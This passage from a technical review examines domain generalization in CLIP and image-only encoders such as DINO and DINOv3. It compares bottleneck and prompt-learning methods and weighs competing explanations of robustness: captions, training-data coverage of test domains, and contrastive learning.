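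CLIP leaves little room for improvement on PACS. *Zero-Shot Domain Generalization via Domain Prompt Learning* (2026), which learns wordings for CLIP's text input, improves on an earlier method of this kind by 0.5 points with a ResNet-50 and 0.1 with ViT-B/16. According to *SHED* (2026), CoOp, another method that learns wordings, does worse than untuned CLIP on PACS and VLCS. On TerraIncognita, however, CoOp raises accuracy from 33.4% to 47.0%.

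A method with a bottleneck scores highest by a wide margin. *Domain Generalization via Text-Anchored Information Bottleneck* (Lyou, Choi and colleagues, 2026) compares it with other methods on CLIP's ViT-B/16 network, using source validation to choose among trained models. CLIP-DTP was the best earlier method in the comparison. MIRO discourages a network from drifting away from what it learned in pretraining.

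| Method on CLIP ViT-B/16 | VLCS | PACS | OfficeHome | TerraIncognita | DomainNet | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tuning, class names only | 82.4 | 96.1 | 82.3 | 34.4 | 49.7 | 69.0 |
| Linear classifier on frozen codes | 83.4 | 97.2 | 82.3 | 57.3 | 58.2 | 75.7 |
| MIRO | 82.2 | 95.6 | 82.5 | 54.3 | 54.0 | 73.7 |
| CLIP-DTP | 84.8 | 97.0 | 87.7 | 63.3 | 63.1 | 79.2 |
| Text-anchored bottleneck | 89.0 | 98.5 | 93.2 | 75.1 | 75.8 | 86.3 |

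The method in the last row scores higher than the approximate optimum of Ruan and colleagues on every dataset except TerraIncognita, although it never trains on the target. Their optimum was therefore a limit only for a small network on top of frozen ViT-B/32 codes.

The method gives each class $k$ a fixed anchor $t_k$, the code that CLIP's text encoder assigns to "a photo of a" followed by the class name. The image encoder is trainable, and its codes have length 1. The loss is

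$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{sem}} - \frac{1}{|K|}\sum_{k \in K}\Big(\beta_1 \cos(t_k, \bar z_k) + \beta_2 \|\bar z_k\|\Big),$$

where $K$ is the set of classes in the batch and $\bar z_k$ is the average code of the images in class $k$. The first term is an ordinary classification loss that compares each image's code with the anchors. The second pulls the average code of a class towards its anchor. The third rewards a long average, which is possible only if the individual codes point in similar directions. Two codes at a right angle have an average of length 0.71, and two identical codes have an average of length 1.

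Lyou and colleagues derive the last two terms from an upper bound on $I[Z;X \mid Y]$, the information the code carries about the image beyond its label. Like the entropy bottleneck, these terms penalize information about the domain without needing domain labels.

Removing terms shows how much each contributes with CLIP:

| Terms in the loss | OfficeHome | PACS | DomainNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | 85.2 | 96.8 | 60.3 |
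| Classification and anchor alignment | 85.9 | 98.2 | 65.9 |
| Classification and long average | 90.8 | 98.1 | 75.2 |
| All three | 93.2 | 98.5 | 75.8 |

A bottleneck can therefore greatly improve a current pretrained network. It is less clear whether it does so by removing information about the domain, because the penalty makes the codes of a class more alike both within and across domains, and the comparison does not separate the two effects. In a plot of the codes for houses in PACS, though, cartoons and sketches form a single cluster, while they remain separate with an earlier method.

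The wording of the anchors matters less than one might expect. With a ResNet-50, random anchors reached 76.6% on OfficeHome and text anchors 79.0%, both above the best earlier result of 74.4%. On DomainNet, which has 345 classes, the gap was much larger, however, with 36.4% for random anchors and 58.3% for text anchors.

Comparisons between papers need care even when the dataset and network have the same names. For a linear classifier on a frozen, ImageNet-trained ResNet-50, Lyou and colleagues report 86.2% on PACS, while Yu and colleagues report 67.3%. This 19-point difference is larger than almost any gain either paper reports for a method. The comparison of loss terms avoids this problem because every row comes from the same researchers and network.

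## Why image-text models are robust: competing explanations

In the DomainBed tests of Ruan and colleagues, most of the improvement over ordinary training came from CLIP itself, which OpenAI had trained without a domain bottleneck. CLIP also loses less accuracy than earlier models in other tests. For example, Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) report in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* that models trained on ImageNet typically lose about 12 percentage points on ImageNetV2, while CLIP loses about 6. ImageNetV2 is a second set of test images, collected by nearly the same procedure as ImageNet's own.

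Because source and target accuracy usually rise together, a fair comparison has to hold source accuracy fixed. Researchers fit a curve $\beta$ that predicts the target accuracy of ordinary ImageNet models from their source accuracy. The effective robustness of a new model $f$ is its height above that curve:

$$\rho(f) = \text{acc}_t(f) - \beta\big(\text{acc}_s(f)\big).$$

If ImageNet models with 75% source accuracy usually score 63% on the target, a model that scores 75% on the source and 69% on the target has an effective robustness of 6 points.

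In these tests, CLIP classifies images without using labelled ImageNet pictures, which is called zero-shot classification. It encodes a phrase such as "a photo of a dog" for every class and picks the class whose phrase has the code most similar to the image's. Ruan and colleagues' theorem is about a learner who fits a predictor to labelled source data, so a good explanation of zero-shot robustness may not explain how well CLIP's codes work for that learner.

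### Captions that link photographs to sketches

Ruan and colleagues attribute CLIP's robustness to its captions, which, unlike image crops, are nearly domain-agnostic. Training with captions should therefore bring the representations of photographs and sketches together, while training with crops should not.

They tested this by repeating their DomainBed experiment with DINO, a 2021 encoder that learns from altered copies of images and uses no text. With CAD, DINO reached 76.1% on PACS, while small CLIP reached 92.0%. On each of the five datasets, DINO was at least 10 points behind small CLIP and also did worse than ERM.

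CLIP and DINO differ in much more than their augmentations. According to *Data or Language Supervision* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), CLIP trained on 400 million images and DINO on 1.28 million. CLIP's images came from all over the web and DINO's from ImageNet, which consists mostly of photographs. The theory requires both training images that cover the target domains and augmentations that are domain-agnostic. Ruan and colleagues chose DINO as an encoder that meets neither condition, so its low scores do not show which one matters.

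They also asked whether a bottleneck during CLIP's own training would have made it more robust. They lacked the resources to retrain CLIP, so they froze the large version and trained a small network on top of it, with and without the entropy bottleneck, using the images and captions of LAION-400M. They then fitted a linear classifier on ImageNet and tested it on seven shifted datasets. The table shows accuracy in percent on three of them. ImageNet-R contains art and other renditions, and ImageNet-A contains photographs that an older network misclassified.

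| Encoder | ImageNet | ImageNet-Sketch | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-A | Mean of all seven shifted sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched CLIP | 75.2 | 41.0 | 62.9 | 27.5 | 52.6 |
| Tuned without bottleneck | 73.8 | 37.0 | 58.1 | 26.0 | 50.0 |
| Tuned with bottleneck | 74.2 | 38.9 | 60.8 | 26.2 | 51.3 |

The bottleneck helped most on renditions and sketches and hardly at all on ImageNet-A, as one would expect if it removes information about style. But it made up for only half of the damage from tuning. Ruan and colleagues suspect that the frozen encoder and the quality of the LAION data held both tuned versions back. They take the result as a sign that training CLIP with a bottleneck from the start would have helped, which is plausible but untested. The experiment can't show whether captions made CLIP robust, because all three encoders learned from captions.

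### Training data that contain the test domains

Fang and colleagues considered five possible causes of the models' robustness: the number of training images, their distribution, the captions, the text prompts at test time and the contrastive loss. Earlier work had ruled out the number of images, since training on a random subset lowers accuracy but leaves effective robustness about the same. In more than a hundred experiments with different prompts, effective robustness rose only when accuracy fell, and mixing the model's answers with random guesses would have the same effect. Contrastive training on ImageNet pictures without text gave little or no effective robustness.

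To isolate the effect of captions, Fang and colleagues recovered the original Flickr titles, descriptions and tags of 463,622 ImageNet training pictures. They trained one network on these pictures with their text and another on the same pictures with class labels. Both models fell close to the same curve, far below OpenAI's CLIP.

Captions therefore do not make a model robust on every set of training images. The result is weaker evidence against Ruan and colleagues' argument, which requires training images from both domains. ImageNet has few drawings, so few captions could link drawings to photographs. The network trained with captions classified only 2.7% of ImageNet-Sketch correctly.

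A second experiment used YFCC-15M, a more varied collection of almost 15 million captioned Flickr images. A CLIP model trained on it reached 37.9% accuracy on ImageNet and an average of 19.9% on the shifted datasets. For comparison, Fang and colleagues trained a network with SimCLR, a contrastive method that uses only images, then fine-tuned it as a classifier on the 11% of images whose title or description named exactly one ImageNet class. This network reached 35.7% on ImageNet and an average of 18.8% on the shifted datasets, with similar effective robustness to CLIP. They conclude that the distribution of training images is the main cause of the robustness, and that captions help indirectly by making it easy to assemble a varied training set.

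This alternative still used text, because its class labels came from the captions. If a painting and a photograph both have "church" in their titles, both get the label "church", which links the two domains in the same way a domain-agnostic augmentation does. The experiment therefore shows that a model can be robust without a text encoder, but does not show whether it can be robust without such links.

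*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) made it clearer what matters in the training distribution. Some of these researchers had earlier removed the training images most similar to the test images, and CLIP had kept most of its robustness. But at least 6.4% of the remaining images were renditions, such as drawings and paintings, so a model could learn what sketches look like without seeing a copy of a test sketch.

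In the new study they removed the whole domain:

1. They labelled 19,000 images from a deduplicated LAION-400M by hand as natural, rendition or ambiguous.
2. They trained classifiers on most of these labels and set strict thresholds, so that about 98% of the images selected for a domain belonged to it. This gave 57 million natural images and 16 million renditions.
3. They trained CLIP from scratch on different mixtures and tested it on datasets from which they had removed images of the wrong domain.

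| Training set of 57 million pairs | Accuracy on natural images (%) | Accuracy on renditions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Natural images only | 39.7 | 17.8 |
| 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0 | 40.8 |
| Random sample of the web data | 37.0 | 39.6 |

On most rendition datasets, the model trained on natural images had about 0.4 times the accuracy of one trained on a random sample of equal size. This ratio hardly changed between 4 million and 57 million training pairs, so within that range more natural images did not make up for the missing renditions. Adding renditions to the training data more than doubled accuracy on renditions and hardly changed accuracy on natural images. Training on the random sample worked almost as well, although only an estimated 8% to 14% of it was clearly renditions.

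### Coverage as knowledge of the target

The theory of Ruan and colleagues is compatible with these findings and even requires something like them. Their result on augmentations assumes that the representor has inputs from every domain, so it doesn't guarantee that a CLIP model trained only on natural images will be robust on renditions.

The findings contradict the common description of CLIP as a model that generalises to domains it has never seen. OpenAI's CLIP probably saw many captioned sketches, which makes its tests on sketches closer to domain adaptation. A caption that names the object is almost a target label. Mayilvahanan and colleagues always added renditions together with their captions, so their experiment doesn't show how much the renditions would have helped on their own.

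CLIP does transfer to an unseen style to some extent. In *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025) trained CLIP on mostly natural images of all classes plus selected styles from DomainNet, then tested it on sketches of a fixed group of classes.

| Added to the natural images | Accuracy on the test sketches (%) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 19.5 |
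| Four other styles | 30.1 |
| Four other styles, and sketches of other DomainNet classes | 28.1 |
| Four other styles, and sketches of classes outside DomainNet | 36.9 |
| Four other styles, and sketches that include the tested classes | 44.3 |

The four other styles, such as clip art and paintings, gave over 40% of the improvement that came from also including sketches of the tested classes. Adding sketches of other DomainNet classes slightly reduced accuracy. Kempf and colleagues suggest that the model learned to associate sketches with the classes it had seen as sketches, which were also possible answers in the test. Adding sketches of classes that were not possible answers raised accuracy to 36.9%.

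Their results for quick drawings, which are rough doodles, bear on the role of captions. After training on quick drawings of some classes, CLIP correctly classified 50.7% of drawings from those classes and 1.7% of drawings from the others. Half of the captions named the style, and the drawings' codes were separate from those of other images. When the researchers used only captions that did not name the style, the drawings' codes mixed with those of other images, but accuracy on drawings from the other classes was only 0.7%.

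This shows that captions that leave out the style cannot replace the missing images. It does not refute Ruan and colleagues' result, because the representor had no drawings of the unseen classes. It also resembles the crossed encoder, which connects the wrong pictures even though its codes overlap perfectly across domains. Kempf and colleagues found that the network's intermediate features for quick drawings were shared less with other styles, even when the final codes overlapped.

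Having similar images in the pretraining data may not be enough either. In *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2024) found the nearest LAION-400M image to each DomainBed test image. The similarity between the two only weakly predicted accuracy after fine-tuning on the source domains. The alignment score predicted accuracy much better. This score is the cosine similarity, before any fine-tuning, between the test image's code and the code of its correct class name.

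DomainBed is split at an alignment score of 0.21. The table gives average accuracy for a CLIP model trained on LAION-400M. CLIPood is a fine-tuning method that keeps the network close to the original CLIP.

| Method | Images with high alignment (%) | Images with low alignment (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 79.0 | 48.1 |
| ERM, fine-tuned on the sources | 71.1 | 47.0 |
| CLIPood, fine-tuned on the sources | 84.7 | 57.1 |
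| Fine-tuned on all domains, including the target | 91.0 | 75.8 |

CLIPood is 6.3 points below the last row on the first group and 18.7 points below it on the second. Teterwak and colleagues conclude that current methods mostly exploit what CLIP learned in pretraining and learn few new features that transfer. But much of both gaps comes from TerraIncognita, a dataset of wildlife camera images. Without it, the gaps are 0.4 and 7.6 points.

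They call the second group "out-of-pretraining", but a low score does not show that such images were missing from CLIP's training data, since the score also tends to be low when the labelled object takes up little of the picture. The split is also partly circular, because it separates images that CLIP already matches to the right word from images that it does not. Still, the result fits a theory in which a domain must be both present in the training data and connected to the right labels.

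Another way to study unseen domains is to make CLIP forget some. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) does this with adversarial training that makes the codes of DomainNet images indistinguishable from those of random noise, while ordinary training on other captioned images preserves CLIP's general abilities. Fine-tuning methods that rely on pretrained weights then showed weaknesses on DomainNet. The forgetting may exaggerate these weaknesses, because an encoder never trained on sketches would not necessarily encode them like noise. Training only on natural images, as Mayilvahanan and colleagues did, is a cleaner test but takes much more compute.

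### Transfer between domains that stay distinguishable

A third explanation does not require matching supports. Shen and colleagues, whose clock and butterfly example showed how crops can link domains, compared contrastive pre-training with DANN, the domain-adversarial method. Both methods used labelled source images and unlabelled target images. On pairs of DomainNet styles, a classifier distinguishing the two domains had an error rate of about 8% with the contrastive encoder and 14% with DANN. The domains were therefore easier to tell apart with the contrastive encoder, but target accuracy was almost the same, at 44.9% for contrastive pre-training and 45.8% for DANN. On two datasets derived from ImageNet, contrastive pre-training had higher target accuracy than DANN, at 75.1% against 71.3% and 62.0% against 57.5%.

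To explain this, they fitted linear classifiers to the codes and compared their directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. On DomainNet, classifiers for the same classes fitted on the source and the target had a similarity of 0.19, while class and domain classifiers had a similarity of 0.02. The network encodes class and domain in nearly perpendicular directions, so a classifier that learns the class direction from photographs gains little from using the domain direction.

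The images that look least typical of their domain seem to link the domains. When Shen and colleagues pre-trained only on images whose domain was easiest to recognise, target accuracy was 4 to 16 points lower than with random subsets of the same size.

This mechanism can explain good average results without contradicting the theorem, since ordinary training may not pick the worst of the source-risk minimisers. It still depends on coverage, because the encoder was trained on images from both domains. Because it needs no captions, it does not by itself explain why CLIP beat DINO.

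Xue and colleagues argue that captions and the contrastive loss do contribute to robustness. Captions help by mentioning background details such as bare trees, and a second mechanism depends on variation within a class. Suppose a picture has two features. The first, $c$, describes the animal and is normally distributed with variance 1, with mean 1 for cows and −1 for the other class. The second, $g$, describes the background and is always close to 1 or −1. It agrees with the label in nearly all training pictures but in only half of the target pictures.

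Under their assumptions, a supervised classifier relies mostly on the background because it varies less, and its target accuracy is at most two thirds. A contrastive model also has to match each cow to its own caption rather than another cow's, so it has a reason to encode how cows differ. If captions describe both features fully, the zero-shot rule is approximately the sign of

$$2c + g.$$

A cow on the usual background gets the right label if $c > -0.5$, which has a probability of 93%. On the wrong background, the label is right only if $c > 0.5$, which has a probability of 69%. Average accuracy is 81%, close to the 84% possible with the animal feature alone. If captions contain only the word "cow", the rule becomes $c + g$, and accuracy on the wrong background falls to 50%.

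Experiments with captioned photographs gave some support to the idea that training on captions improves robustness. At equal source accuracy, contrastive models did better than supervised ones on shifted versions of ImageNet, and replacing the captions with class labels reduced their robustness. But the contrastive models had lower source accuracy, so their accuracy on the shifted images was about the same as that of the supervised models.

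This seems to conflict with Fang and colleagues' finding that captions gave no benefit on identical images. The captions may explain the difference, since Flickr titles and tags often omit how the object looks. Kempf and colleagues also found CLIP more robust than supervised classifiers on the same mixtures of domains, and suggest that rich captions are the reason. According to *Distributionally Robust Classification on a Data Budget* (2023), the cause was still an open question, and studies of it have to control for the pre-training data.

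The guarantees of Xue and colleagues apply only to zero-shot classification. A classifier fitted to source labels can learn to rely on the background again, and Xue and colleagues note that CLIP's advantage shrank after such fitting in OpenAI's tests. Teterwak and colleagues likewise found that fine-tuning with ERM lowered accuracy on well-aligned images from 79.0% to 71.1%. But in the DomainBed comparison by Lyou and colleagues, a linear classifier fitted on frozen CLIP codes beat zero-shot classification on average, which suggests that much of the harm from fine-tuning comes from changing the encoder.

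### Image-only encoders since 2025

Newer image-only encoders have surpassed the DINO result of 2022. *DINOv3* describes an encoder trained without captions on far more images than the original DINO. The new encoder's accuracy is within a point of the best image-text encoders on ImageNet-Sketch and comparable to them on ImageNet-R, where it gained 10 points over DINOv2. Of the encoders compared, it is the most robust to corruptions such as noise and blur.

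Captions are therefore not necessary for robustness to changes of style. This is consistent with the result of Ruan and colleagues, who showed only that suitable augmentations are sufficient. The original DINO's poor performance is no longer evidence that image-only training cannot produce robust codes. It more likely reflected the small, uniform training set. Comparing DINOv3 with image-text models does not show how much captions contribute, because the models also differ in training data and size.

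Liu and colleagues trained a CLIP model and a DINO model with the same architecture on the same 10 million web images. They then fitted linear classifiers to each model's representations.

| Test set | CLIP (%) | DINO (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 65.8 | 66.4 |
| ImageNetV2 | 53.0 | 53.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 90.7 | 92.1 |
| CIFAR-10.1 | 82.8 | 86.0 |
| Car models | 74.7 | 54.1 |
| Bird species | 52.3 | 43.0 |

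CLIP and DINO both lost about 13 points from ImageNet to ImageNetV2. CLIP lost 7.9 points and DINO lost 6.1 from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, to its newer version, CIFAR-10.1. Captions gave no extra robustness in these tests, which supports Fang and colleagues. But captions helped greatly with cars and birds, so at least here they preserved details that distinguish similar classes.

ImageNetV2 and CIFAR-10.1 contain newly collected photographs, whereas the argument about domain-agnostic captions concerns changes such as from photographs to sketches. Liu and colleagues also looked for pairs of images that CLIP coded as similar and DINO as different, or the reverse. CLIP tended to give similar codes to images of the same kind of object in different styles, while DINO tended to do so for images with similar colours and styles. Ruan and colleagues would predict this difference, but these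 tests do not show whether it makes CLIP more accurate on sketches.
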